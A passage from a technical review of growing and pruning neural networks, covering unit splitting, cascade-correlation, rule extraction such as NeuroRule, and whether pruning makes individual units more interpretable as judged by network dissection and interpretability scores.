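If some direction $v$ makes $v^\top M v$ negative, splitting the unit along it lowers the error. The best direction is the eigenvector of *M* with the lowest eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue measures how much the unit would gain from a split. If every eigenvalue is positive, no small split of this unit helps. Liu and colleagues prove that two copies are always enough, and that the gains from splitting different units add up as long as the copies stay close together. The method can therefore rank all the units in a network and split those that would gain the most. Optimal Brain Damage had to assume that the effects of its deletions add up in this way.

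In one experiment, the method split prototypes, which are units whose weights are forced to resemble real images, using a design from another group. Starting from a single prototype for handwritten digits, it tended to pick blurry prototypes and split each into two clearer ones. In this design, the units with the most to gain from a split were also the hardest to interpret. The result is encouraging, but ordinary hidden units are not constrained to resemble images.

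Splitting can also make a network harder to interpret, because the two copies start out nearly identical and may stay that way. Jin and Li (2026), in *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks*, tested a different rule for dividing units and counted the duplicates. When new units inherited their parents' weights in full and training used plain gradient descent, 36% of the established units in the second hidden layer and 42% in the third responded almost identically to some other unit. With Adam, a training procedure that adjusts the step size for each weight, the share was at most 9%. Building each new unit from two parents also kept the share at or below 9% in every setting.

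### Fitting new units to what is missing

Other methods calculate a new unit's starting weights directly. Several use singular value decomposition, which breaks a table of numbers into component patterns and ranks them by strength. GradMax, as de Lambilly and Duffner describe it, sets a new unit's incoming weights to zero, so the unit does nothing at first and adding it barely disturbs what the network has learned. It then uses the decomposition to choose outgoing weights that make the gradient as large as possible, so that the unit can learn quickly.

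TINY comes closer to cascade-correlation. Mounir, Douka and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Level Architecture Growth*, adapt it as follows:

1. For each training example, calculate how a layer's output would have to change to reduce the error fastest.
2. Work out how much of that change the layer's existing weights could produce, and subtract it. What remains is called the expressivity bottleneck.
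3. Use singular value decomposition to find the new units that would best supply the missing part, and keep those whose singular value is at least 10% of the largest.
4. Try adding them at full strength, half strength, one-tenth strength and zero, and keep whichever gives the lowest error. If zero wins, leave the network as it is.

The XOR network without hidden units is an extreme case because the bottleneck is the entire desired change. The output needs to change by −0.5, +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5 on the four inputs, but adjusting the two input weights and the bias can't produce any part of that pattern.

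Singular value decomposition replaces the random pool with a calculation, but ties can remain. When two singular values are equal, any rotation of the corresponding pair of patterns fits the data equally well. Near-ties were common in one of the three networks that Mounir and colleagues grew. Its candidates had such similar values that the 10% rule typically kept all of them, compared with 15% of candidates in the network where growth worked best.

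### Adding everywhere and pruning back

De Lambilly and Duffner's method, which uses the gates and the penalty for each open gate discussed under pruning, does not choose where to add units. Whenever the number of open gates has almost stopped falling, it adds units to every layer and an extra layer at the end of every block of layers, then relies on the gates to switch off whatever is not needed.

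De Lambilly and Duffner first set the weights from new units to old ones at zero to avoid disturbing the trained part of the network, but the method then removed every new unit. Open gates were penalized from the start, while the new weights were not yet reducing the error, so closing the gates always lowered the total loss. Random starting weights solved the problem because they sent noise to the old units, which training then had to turn into something useful. Whether a unit survives can therefore depend on how it was added as well as on what it might have learned.

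Methods described as growing a network can make it smaller overall. In the run on small photographs that de Lambilly and Duffner analyse in detail, just before the first growth phase the network had more than 700,000 weights that were almost certain to stay open. After twelve growth phases and a final round of pruning, it had slightly more than 200,000. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte, 2026) goes further and, despite its title, describes a pruning method. The method begins with a network that is larger than necessary, then penalises it for every channel, layer and time step it uses.

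### What sets the final size

If growth stops when the task is done, a network's final size should partly reflect how hard the task is. Results in *FlowGenesis* (Kazanskii, 2026) seem to support this. The method splits units whose average activation keeps changing a lot between batches of examples, and removes units whose activation is both low and steady. On pictures of clothing, networks that started with 20, 40, 80 and 160 units all ended with an average of 51 to 62.

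The settings seem to affect a network's final size more than the task does. Networks trained on small photographs ended with 60 to 64 units, and those trained on news articles, a very different problem, ended with 57 to 64. Raising the threshold for splitting from 0.15 to 0.45 cut the final size on the clothing pictures from about 155 units to 20. With removal switched off, the networks ended with 121 to 282 units, depending on where they had started.

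Kazanskii also tested whether it matters which units the method splits. Among the units that passed the threshold, splitting the least changeable first gave networks of about the same size and accuracy as splitting the most changeable first. Ignoring the threshold and splitting units at random gave 141 units instead of 57, and slightly better accuracy (87.9% against 87.0%). The signal meant to guide growth seems mainly to have limited how many units were added.

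Networks of the same size did not have the same units, either. Kazanskii paired up the units of separately trained networks as well as possible and compared their weights. On the clothing pictures, the similarity averaged about 0.43, where 1 means that two units' weights have the same pattern, although the networks agreed on roughly 91% of their answers.

Jin and Li are more open about the role of the settings. In their method, every layer receives a fixed budget of "nutrient", and each unit gets a share that depends on how much the units above use it. A unit divides if its share is large enough and dies if its share is too small. The budget controls the layer's size, and in their main experiment the number of units in each layer settled at roughly twice the budget. When they removed the fixed budget and trained with Adam on a long series of changing tasks, all 15 networks kept growing until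 they filled the available storage.

### Whether grown networks are smaller

Grown networks are sometimes smaller than fixed or pruned ones at equal or better accuracy, but not reliably. The table compares them on the same tasks. Parity is the task of deciding whether an odd number of inputs are on.

| Source | Task | Grown network | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fahlman and Lebiere | Two spirals | 12 to 19 hidden units | Fixed: 10 hidden units |
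| Fahlman and Lebiere | Parity of eight inputs | 4 or 5 hidden units | Fixed: 16 hidden units |
| Liu and colleagues | Spoken keywords | 95.4% with 283,000 weights | Fixed: 94.9% with 414,000 weights |
| de Lambilly and Duffner | CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.2% with 158,000 weights | Pruned: 92.7% with 37,000 weights |
| Mounir and colleagues | Imagined movements from brain waves | 2.9 points higher, with about 60,000 weights | Fixed: about 105,000 weights |

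Cascade-correlation's gain on the two spirals was in speed. It needed 1,700 passes through the examples on average, while the fixed network with ten hidden units had needed 60,000. Fahlman and Lebiere call their networks "reasonably small (though not optimal)". Counting units also makes a cascade look smaller than it is, because each new unit connects to all the earlier ones. With 15 hidden units, a grown network has 168 weights on this task, counting biases, while an earlier fixed network with shortcut connections had 138. The last hidden unit in the cascade has 17 incoming weights, 14 of them from other hidden units that a reader would have to understand first.

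The parity result looks much better for growth, but the grown networks used Gaussian units and direct connections from inputs to outputs. The comparison also didn't include a search for the smallest fixed network that would work, so the fixed network's 16 units may have been more than the task needed.

Liu and colleagues also found that splitting gave higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 than two pruning methods from 2017 at similar network sizes. When they kept the layer sizes that splitting had found but retrained from random weights, the accuracy was about as good or better. Much of the benefit therefore came from how splitting distributed units among the layers, and anyone who already knew those layer sizes could have trained the small network directly.

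In De Lambilly and Duffner's experiments, alternating growth with pruning clearly beat their own pruning alone. Without growth phases, the same starting network ended with about 697,000 weights on CIFAR-10 and slightly lower accuracy. But the pruning method in the table, ART, did better with less than a quarter of the weights. Another method, RigL, which removes connections and adds new ones during training, reached 93.1% accuracy with 93,000 weights. De Lambilly and Duffner reply that most of the rival methods, though not ART, depend on a well-chosen starting design, and that some of the rival methods used the test images during training.

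Mounir and colleagues made the most careful comparison. They grew three kinds of network on twelve sets of brain recordings and compared each with its usual fixed version, person by person. The grown networks could not become wider than the fixed versions, except for the third, whose design did not match that of its fixed version. The first network, shown in the table, was ahead for 240 of 324 people when training and testing used the same recording session, and typically stopped at 26 filters out of a possible 40. The second grew to its full width in 78% of runs and was about level with the fixed version. The third was 3.6 to 7.3 points behind, but the researchers do not blame growth alone because the designs differed.

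Mounir and colleagues did not train a fixed network with 26 filters, so even in the good result, part of the gain could come from the smaller width rather than from growth. They doubt that the usual width is too large for short recordings, because the grown network had no advantage on the smallest training sets. The two versions also ran on different code, which could have affected the comparison.

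Jin and Li did include a control of equal size. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units on five kinds of images, then moved it to a narrower set of images with their division-and-death rule switched on. It shrank to about 100 or 200 units per layer, depending on the budget. On the common kinds of image, it was 1.5 to 1.7 points more accurate than a fixed network of the same final size when both were trained with Adam, and 0.4 to 0.7 points more accurate with plain gradient descent. On a kind of image that had become rare, the fixed network was more accurate under plain gradient descent. With the smaller budget, it was 2.1 points less accurate than the full-size original, while the shrinking network was 5.0 points less accurate.

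## Small grown and pruned networks that could be read in full

The argument looks strongest for networks that have only a few units and whose inputs have ordinary names, such as a person's age or the smell of a mushroom. In the 1990s, researchers grew and pruned many such networks, and in some cases they wrote out what the whole network computed.

### Contributions in grown networks

Growing a small network did not by itself make it readable. A common way to study a network was to record its hidden units' activations for every input and look for patterns. This works if the inputs affect the outputs only through the hidden units. In a network grown by cascade-correlation, the inputs also connect directly to the outputs, and those connections determine much of the output.

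The XOR network with an AND unit has this problem. Its output is $x_1 + x_2 - 2\,\text{AND}$, and the AND unit is off for inputs 00, 01 and 10. Someone who looked only at this hidden unit could not tell these inputs apart, although the correct answer is 0 for 00 and 1 for 01 and 10.

Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, dealt with this by adapting a method of Sanger's called contribution analysis. A contribution is the amount that one unit adds to the total of one output:

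$$c_{ijk} = w_{jk}\, a_{ij}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the activation of unit *j* on input pattern *i*, and $w_{jk}$ is the weight from that unit to output *k*. Unit *j* can be either a hidden unit or an input. In the XOR network the contributions are:

| Inputs | First input | Second input | AND unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
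| 11 | +1 | +1 | −2 | 0 |

For input 11, the two inputs each contribute +1 to the output, and the AND unit contributes −2, which cancels them. In this network, the unit corrects an overshoot, which is hard to see from its activation or its weight alone.

Shultz and Elman, like Sanger, also multiplied each contribution by the sign of the correct answer, so that a positive contribution always pushed the output toward the correct answer. The correct answer for input 11 is the lower one, so the contributions become −1, −1 and +2.

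A table this small needs no further analysis, but for larger ones Shultz and Elman used principal component analysis. Their tables had a row for each input pattern and a column for each weight into an output. The method finds the direction along which the rows differ most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining differences, and so on. Each direction, or component, is a mixture of contributions, and every input pattern has a score on it. If the patterns with one correct answer score high and the others score low, that component separates the answers.

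They tried this on three tasks, with three networks for each version of a task. The first was a continuous XOR, in which the inputs are the coordinates of a point in a square and the answer depends on which quarter the point is in. The second was to judge whether the sum or product of two digits was greater than, less than or equal to a third number. The third was the two-spirals problem that Fahlman and Lebiere had used.

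In the networks that only did addition, one component separated "greater" from "less", and another separated "equal" from both. The hidden unit mainly detected equality. It did not have to do the addition, because every unit already sums its inputs.

On the two spirals, the analysis showed that the networks exploited the symmetry of the problem, but not how they told the spirals apart. This was probably because the contributions had been multiplied by the sign of the correct answer. Every point $(x, y)$ on one spiral has a counterpart $(-x, -y)$ on the other, and later work found that the two points had exactly opposite scores on every component. If their contributions are also opposite, multiplying by the sign makes the two points' rows in the table identical, so no analysis of that table could separate the spirals.

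Shultz and Oshima-Takane (1994), in *Analysis of unscaled contributions in cross connected networks*, therefore dropped the sign. This made the inputs more visible in the results but still did not separate the spirals. Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane, in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*, found a second problem, which was that the earlier analyses had rescaled every column of contributions to have the same spread. A contribution is a weight times an activation, so the rescaling removed the size of the weight, even though contributions had been used in order to take the weights into account. The table below shows what each version recovered.

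| Task | With the sign | Without the sign | Without the sign or the rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous XOR | The four quarters, but no clear role for each component | Both coordinates, then the answer | The answer, then both coordinates |
| Addition and multiplication | Answer and operation, mixed together | Mostly the input numbers | Answer, operation and the two digits, one component each |
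| Two spirals | Symmetry only | Symmetry only | Which spiral, for 172 of 194 points |

The last version summarised fairly complicated networks in a few components. The continuous XOR networks had five or six hidden units, and in the one that Shultz and colleagues describe in detail, three components accounted for 96% of the variation in contributions. An arithmetic network with seven or eight hidden units needed four components to account for 88.9%. Networks trained on the same task differed in their weights and often in their number of hidden units, but had much the same components. This is an advantage over reading the weights, which would have made it look as if each network had its own solution.

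Some of the components are less impressive than they look, though. Because the inputs feed the outputs directly, the table has a column for each input that is just a multiple of that input's value. Components that follow the inputs are therefore unsurprising. In the arithmetic networks, for example, the component that separated multiplication from addition depended strongly on the input that specified the operation. The components also describe the network as a whole rather than its individual units. In one continuous XOR network, three hidden units all played a major part in separating the two answers.

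If a hidden unit does the job that its component suggests, removing it should impair that job and leave others mostly intact. Both papers propose this test, but neither reports running it.

### From a pruned network to a few rules

Someone still has to interpret the output of contribution analysis. Rule extraction is meant to produce a list of if-then rules that anyone can apply without the network.

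Pruning helps here because each on-off input doubles the number of possible input patterns. A table of one unit's output for every pattern of 20 inputs has $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 rows, while a table for four inputs has 16. Removing 16 of the unit's 20 connections therefore makes the table 65,536 times shorter.

Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995), in *NeuroRule*, took one network through the whole process. Their data described 1,000 imaginary people by nine attributes, including salary, commission, age, education, make of car and size of loan. A formula that used only age and salary put each person into Group A or Group B:

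| Age | Salary range for Group A |
|---|---|
| Under 40 | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| 40 to 59 | 75,000 to 125,000 |
| 60 or over | 25,000 to 75,000 |

Lu and colleagues recovered this formula from a trained network as follows:

1. Turn the attributes into on-off inputs. Salary, for example, becomes a set of questions such as "is it at least 50,000?" The nine attributes produce 86 inputs.
2. Train a network with four hidden units, using a penalty that drives small weights towards zero.
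3. Remove each connection from an input to a hidden unit if its weight, multiplied by the hidden unit's largest outgoing weight, is small. Retrain, and repeat for as long as the network classifies more than 90% of the training examples correctly.
4. Group each hidden unit's activations, which can be anywhere from −1 to 1, into a few levels. Replace every activation with the average of its group, and use narrower groups if this costs too much accuracy.
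5. List the network's answer for every combination of levels, and write rules that cover the list.
6. Work out which inputs put each hidden unit at each level, and substitute these conditions into the rules.

Pruning left 17 connections out of 386. (That is Lu and colleagues' count; the layout they describe seems to have 356.) Three hidden units remained, with four, two and five inputs, so the longest table had only 32 rows. The activations fell into three, two and three levels, which gave 18 combinations, and five of these led to Group A. One of the resulting rules applied only to people who were both under 40 and at least 60, so Lu and colleagues discarded it. These four remained, with everyone else in Group B:

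- Salary under 100,000, no commission, age under 40.
- Salary of at least 25,000, some commission, age 60 or over.
- Salary under 125,000, no commission, age 40 to 59.
- Salary from 50,000 to 100,000, age under 40.

The original formula does not mention commission. In this data, however, people earn a commission only if their salary is below 75,000, so "no commission" means a salary of at least 75,000. With that substitution, the rules match the formula. The rules also show, as a list of correct answers would not, that the network partly relied on commission as a stand-in for salary. This would matter if the company changed how it paid people.

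The pruned network correctly classified 96.3% of the training examples, which contained some deliberate noise, and all 1,000 test examples. C4.5, a standard program for building decision trees, scored 98.7% on the training examples and 96.0% on the test examples. Its tree yielded 18 rules, a few of which used irrelevant attributes such as the size of a person's loan.

One of the three hidden units was at its lowest level for everyone who earned a commission, and for people aged 40 to 59 with no commission and a salary under 125,000. No ordinary concept covers both groups, and the unit helped to produce a sensible rule only in combination with the other two. Lu and colleagues did not need the argument's second premise, about units with clearer meanings, because the tables were short enough to work through regardless of what the units meant.

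The results were worse for a harder formula that also used education. The pruned network classified 92.9% of test examples correctly, and it yielded five rules for Group A. In a test on 10,000 people, two of the rules never put anyone in Group A wrongly, but the other three were right only 78.3%, 89.4% and 92.3% of the time. None of the five rules covers people under 40 with little education who earn between 25,000 and 50,000, although the formula places them in Group A.

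Some hidden units keep too many inputs even after pruning. In *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, Setiono (1997) trains a new small network to predict such a unit's activation level, prunes that network, and repeats the process if necessary. Lu and colleagues needed this step for a genetics problem with 60 attributes. The rules then describe the new network, which may not match the original unit perfectly.

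### Whether the rules match the network

Rules are accurate if they give the correct answer, and they have high fidelity if they give the same answer as the network. A reader who wants to understand the network, rather than just classify well, needs fidelity. Lu and colleagues blamed the mistakes in their education rules on the pruned network, not on the extraction. If so, the rules were inaccurate because they faithfully reproduced the network's mistakes, and a reader could have used them to find where the network went wrong.

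For the simpler formula, the rules must have agreed with the network on every test example, because the network got every example right and the rules match the formula that defines the right answers. When the network makes mistakes, accuracy figures are not enough to establish the rules' fidelity to it.

*Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks* (Kamruzzaman and Hasan, 2010) describes a method that adds hidden units one at a time until the network is accurate enough, prunes it, and then extracts rules in much the same way as NeuroRule. On records of breast tumours, the method produced a network with one hidden unit and five connections. The unit's activations fell into three levels, one of which covered only six of the 350 training examples. The single extracted rule classifies a tumour as benign if its scores for clump thickness, bare nuclei and mitosis are at most 0.6, 0.5 and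 0.3 respectively, and as malignant otherwise.

The rule and the network each classified 336 of 349 test cases correctly. Kamruzzaman and Hasan describe their extracted rules as a one-to-one mapping of the network, but equal accuracy does not establish that. The rule and the network could have disagreed on as few as 0 cases, if they made the same 13 mistakes, or as many as 26, if they shared none. The rule's fidelity, meaning how often it agreed with the network, was therefore between 92.6% and 100%.

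The network's design also shows that the mapping cannot be exact. Its one hidden unit adds up three weighted scores, so low scores on some measurements can offset a high score on another, whereas the rule's three separate cut-offs don't allow this. The network and the rule must therefore classify some possible tumours differently, whether or not any of them were in the test set.

Alexander and Mozer proposed a check that compares a rule with the weights directly. It uses an idealised set of weights that would carry out the rule exactly, and measures how far the real ones are from it:

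$$\text{extraction error} = 100\% \times \frac{\lVert t^* - w \rVert^2}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

Here *w* is the list of a unit's real weights and $t^*$ is the nearest idealised list. Suppose a unit has weights of 3.1, 2.9 and 0.2, and the nearest rule gives the first two inputs equal weight and the third none. The idealised weights are 3, 3 and 0, and the error is 0.3%. If the real weights are 3, 1.5 and 0.5, the closest version of the same rule has weights of 2.25, 2.25 and 0, and the error is 12%. This check does not use the correct answers, so a rule cannot pass it merely by being right about the task. However, it does not directly measure how often the rule and the unit give different outputs.

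### Structural learning with forgetting

NeuroRule prunes a network and then sorts its activations into levels, whereas Ishikawa's structural learning with forgetting encourages both few connections and distinct activation levels during training. In *Neural networks approach to rule extraction*, Ishikawa (1995) attributed the difficulty of extracting rules mainly to distributed representations, in which several hidden units jointly perform one function.

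Forgetting is the penalty that subtracts a fixed amount from every weight at each step, which leaves only a skeleton of the network. A second penalty acts on the hidden units:

$$J_h = J + \varepsilon \sum_i \min(h_i,\, 1 - h_i)$$

*J* is the quantity that training would otherwise minimise, $h_i$ is the activation of hidden unit *i*, between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is largest for a unit at 0.5, a fifth as large for one at 0.9, and zero for one that is fully on or off. Training therefore pushes units towards being either on or off, which makes them easy to express in rules. Near the end of training, forgetting applies only to weights that are already small, so that the useful ones can recover from being shrunk.

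Ishikawa and Yamamoto (1994), in *Discovery of Rules and Generalization by Structural Learning of Neural Networks*, used the method to find logical rules for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The mushroom data has more than 8,000 samples, each described by 22 attributes such as odour, cap colour and gill size (Duch, *Extraction of logical rules and selection of features using neural networks*). It suits this kind of work very well because any rule that uses these attributes is already in words a mushroom picker would understand.

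Continuous measurements are harder, because a hidden unit's yes-or-no output then depends on a weighted sum of several numbers. To handle this, Ishikawa trained a series of networks with different limits on the number of connections into each hidden unit, then chose the one with the best balance between error and complexity. According to a project summary in KAKEN, a Japanese database of research grants, three rules with at most three attributes each accounted for 148 of 150 iris flowers, and four rules with at most two attributes each accounted for all 215 cases in a set of thyroid diagnoses. These figures cover the whole data sets, so they do not show how well the rules would work on new cases. According to the same summary, results were not yet satisfactory for problems that mixed continuous and discrete inputs.

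Ishikawa (2000) later extracted rules in stages, starting with a few dominant rules and then adding less important rules and exceptions. This suits a reader who wants the gist of a network first.

### Forgetting in a larger network

*Fine Tuning Method by using Knowledge Acquisition from Deep Belief Network* (Kamada and Ichimura, 2016) applied Ishikawa's penalties to a much larger network that grows and shrinks. The network is a deep belief network, a stack of layers that each learn to represent patterns in the activity of the layer below. The method splits a hidden unit in two if its weights keep fluctuating, removes units that rarely activate, and adds another layer if the existing ones cannot represent the data well enough. The network grew to five layers when trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

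In some ways the result resembles the small networks. One layer had 369 hidden units, but no more than four were on for any photograph. Kamada and Ichimura traced the active units for correctly and incorrectly classified photographs, looked for where the paths diverged, and wrote six rules to correct the errors. The rule for cats switches off unit 301 in the fourth layer if units 281, 85 and 0 in the third layer are all on. With these rules, accuracy on the test images rose from 92.4% to 98.6%.

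The improvement is hard to interpret because Kamada and Ichimura found the faulty paths by running the test images through the network, then measured the gain on those same images. The rules are also much less informative than the mushroom rules, although they have the same if-then form. Nobody has established what unit 281 responds to, so a reader learns how to stop some cats from being labelled as dogs, but not how the network recognises a cat.

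### Why the method does not carry over

The early networks had several advantages that had little to do with growth or pruning. Many of the tasks were easy. Kamruzzaman, Hasan and colleagues (2010), in *Medical Diagnosis Using Neural Network*, also grew networks on the breast tumour data. One hidden unit classified 98% of the test cases correctly and four classified 96%, so the task did not need a larger network. Duch et al. (2000) complained that researchers often tested such methods on artificial problems without noise, and that it was not clear the methods were useful on large amounts of real data.

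The tables also depended on units with few connections and only a few activation levels. Thrun pointed out that some methods got these properties through special training or design, and therefore did not work on networks in general. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* mentions another common assumption, that training does not change the meaning of the units very much. That is reasonable if someone builds the network from existing knowledge and labels each unit at the start, but units that begin with random weights have no initial labels.

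Modern networks lack most of these advantages, even after heavy pruning. Each hidden unit in Llama-3.1-8B receives 4,096 numbers. If pruning removed 99% of its incoming connections, about 41 would remain. Even if each of those inputs could only be on or off, a full table for the unit would have about 2.2 trillion rows. The inputs actually vary continuously, so before making such a table, someone would have to group their values into levels without changing what the network does.

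Even with a shorter table, a reader might not know what the inputs mean. "Age under 40" means something by itself, but "the 212th pixel is bright" does not, because the same pixel can be part of a cat's ear in one photograph and part of the sky in another. Beyond the first layer, a unit's inputs are mostly the results of earlier calculations, which nobody has named. A reader would have to find out what inputs like these represent before turning the unit into a useful rule.

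## Whether single units become more meaningful

In a network with three or four hidden units, a person can judge whether each one has a clear meaning. Modern image classifiers have thousands of units, so testing the second premise, that each unit has a clearer meaning in the smaller network, requires an automatic measure of clarity. Researchers have used several such measures, which give high scores for different properties.

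### Matching units to labelled concepts

Network dissection, the method that *Network Dissection* (2017) introduced, compares where a unit is active with where a recognisable thing appears. It relies on Broden, a set of images with pixel-by-pixel labels for colours, textures, objects, scenes and other concepts. A unit in a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so it produces a grid of activations, called an activation map, instead of a single number. The method works as follows:

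1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the cut-off that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the cut-off.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that have both the mark and the concept's label by the number that have at least one of them.
5. Assign the best-matching concept to the unit if the result is above a threshold.

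In symbols, if $M_k(x)$ is the marked area for unit *k* in image *x*, and $L_c(x)$ is the area with the label for concept *c*, the overlap is

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

A perfect match scores 1, but the threshold was only 0.04 in the original method, according to *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), and Frankle and Bau used 0.05. Suppose a unit is strongly active on 1,000 pixels, dogs cover 1,000 pixels, and the two areas share 100. The overlap is 100 / 1,900, or 0.053, so the unit counts as a dog detector even though 90% of its strong activity is elsewhere. The unit that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs could easily pass. Dissection therefore counts units that have at least one recognisable meaning, even if they have others.

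The method can also miss units with a clear meaning. Every unit is, by definition, active at 0.5% of positions. If a concept covers more than 10% of the total image area, a unit active only on that concept cannot reach 0.05. The same is true of a unit that is active everywhere the concept appears, if the concept covers less than 0.025% of the area. Bai and colleagues add that the list of concepts is fixed and hard to extend, and that its labels, often single words, are a poor fit for units in the middle layers.

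Even so, dissection detects a real property of trained networks. Suppose one unit's activation, *c*, tracks cars and another's, *d*, tracks dogs. If two units that output *c* + *d* and *c* − *d* replaced them, the next layer could still recover both original numbers by adding and subtracting (provided the new units can output negative numbers), but neither new unit would have a single meaning. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) found that the units of trained networks match concepts better than random mixtures of this kind do, although the mixtures are equally powerful. Training therefore seems to align units with concepts to some extent.

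How interpretable a network's units are depends on more than its size. *Network Dissection* compared several versions of one network with the same layout and found fewer interpretable units when training included batch normalisation, a step that rescales each layer's activations. The paper suggests this may be because the step makes it easy for the network to mix its units. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that larger models and larger datasets did not make individual units more interpretable. This gives less reason to expect that making a network smaller would help much.

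### What dissection found in pruned networks

Frankle and Bau ran network dissection on ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They considered three hypotheses about pruning: that it reveals a simpler function, that it squeezes concepts together, and that it makes no real difference until it reduces accuracy.

In each round, Frankle and Bau removed 20% of the remaining weights and retrained with the lottery ticket procedure, but reset to a point early in training instead of to the very start. (The paper describes removing the weights with the "highest magnitudes", evidently a slip, since the methods it cites remove the lowest.) The pruned networks kept all their units, so they could in principle have had as many interpretable ones as the original. Frankle and Bau examined 2,048 units in the last group of layers, where they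 expected to find detectors for objects and scenes, and ran the experiment three times from different random starting weights.

All three runs gave much the same result. For the first eight rounds of pruning, which left 16.8% of the weights, accuracy matched that of the original network, and the number of interpretable units and the number of different concepts they covered stayed about the same. After that, accuracy and both counts fell together. With 10% of the weights left, accuracy was a percentage point lower, and it dropped steeply with further pruning. The paper's abstract puts the turning point at "more than 90%" of weights removed, but only 83.2% had been removed after eight rounds.

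Frankle and Bau concluded in favour of the third hypothesis. Removing weights that the network didn't need for accuracy neither reduced its interpretability nor improved it. During pruning, concepts for objects and scenes appeared and disappeared more than simpler ones, and they were more likely to be lost under extreme pruning. Frankle and Bau suggest that losing these concepts may partly explain why accuracy fell.

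Although the total stayed fairly steady, many individual units changed. After 89% of the weights had been pruned, nearly 80% of the units that were interpretable in the original network were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. Together, these figures imply that only about 56% of the labels given to the original network's interpretable units would still apply. Since the total had fallen only a little by then, other units must have become interpretable. It is hard to know how much of this turnover pruning caused, because the procedure also retrains the network almost from the start, and Frankle and Bau do not report how many labels survive the same retraining without pruning. They point out that gentler finetuning might preserve more of the original units.

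A bigger problem with using this result against the second premise is that the count does not reflect improvements in units already above the threshold. A unit whose overlap with "dog" rose from 0.06 to 0.30 would become much easier to interpret, but the count would not change. Nor would it change if a unit that responded to dogs and lamps stopped responding to lamps. The experiment is good evidence that pruning does not turn many meaningless units into meaningful ones, but weaker evidence that it does not make units that already had some meaning easier to interpret.

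The survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) nevertheless treats it as a warning, citing it together with a study of sparse attention that also failed to find clearer units. According to the survey, sparsity makes the relationships between units easier to analyse but may not make the units themselves any clearer.

### A score that a broken network can pass

A different measure gives the same answer, but it also shows that such an answer can mean little. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) pruned GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, the network in which Olah and colleagues found their polysemantic unit. They used Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel's Mechanistic Interpretability Score, which is based on a task for a human observer. The observer sees images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly,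 then predicts which new images will activate it strongly. This is easy if the unit responds to something visible and consistent. The score replaces the observer with an automatic measure of how similar two images look, so it can cover a whole network, and it needs no list of concepts.

Von Rad and Seuffert tried removing individual weights, whole channels, and the connections from particular input channels. The last method gave the best accuracy. With 60% of all weights removed and 50 further passes through the training data, the network classified 72.3% of images correctly, against 72.1% for an unpruned network given the same extra training. Because the pruned network was about as accurate, this is a fair setting in which to look for clearer units.

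The correlation between the share of weights removed and the average score was 0.092, so a straight-line relationship with the pruning rate would account for less than 1% of the variation in scores (0.092² ≈ 0.008). This gives no support to the idea that pruning makes units clearer, although a single correlation could miss a rise followed by a fall, or opposite trends for different pruning methods.

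Some of the networks in the comparison had lost most of their weights to pruning and were not retrained. They classified about 0.1% of images correctly, which is what random guessing achieves with 1,000 classes. Several of these networks still had high interpretability scores.

Von Rad and Seuffert do not think this is necessarily a fault. A network that mainly told colours apart would be useless for recognising animals, but a person could predict very well which of its units would respond to an orange picture. Work on untrained networks makes the explanation more plausible, because their units can already respond consistently to colour. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports that simple image properties such as colour are enough to predict the activations of units whose weights are still random, whereas class labels predict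 those of trained units better.

The score therefore measures whether a unit responds similarly to images that look alike, which is useful to know and arguably one part of having a clear meaning. But people interpret units to find out how a network reaches its answers, and a unit can be perfectly predictable while contributing nothing to any correct answer. Pruning could in principle destroy a network's detectors for ears and wheels and leave its detectors for the color orange without changing the average score.

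The score can also be low for units that have a clear meaning. The units in the last layer are the only ones whose meanings are known in advance, because each stands for one class. They should be the easiest to interpret, but their scores were low in every model that von Rad and Seuffert tested. In three pruned models, they found correlations below 0.09 between how well the network recognised a class and the score of that class's unit. Perhaps the similarity measure is the cause, since it may rate two photographs of the same breed of dog, one on a beach and one on a sofa, as less alike than two pictures with a lot of orange in them.

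Network dissection is less prone to this problem because it reports colour, texture, object and scene detectors separately. A broken network would presumably keep some colour detectors but lose its object detectors. The breakdown would show this, but a single total could hide it because it counts both kinds of detector equally.

### Maps of where a network looks

Many studies of pruning and interpretability do not look at units at all. The most common alternative is an attribution map, a picture that marks the pixels with the most influence on one decision. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, pruned two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and ResNet50, and two vision transformers, ViT-B/32 and Swin. They then scored the maps against outlines of the objects in the pictures. Their main score is the share of a map's total relevance that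 lies inside the outline:

$$\text{RMA} = \frac{R_{\text{within}}}{R_{\text{total}}}$$

A second score takes as many of the top-ranked pixels as the outline contains and works out what fraction of them fall inside it.

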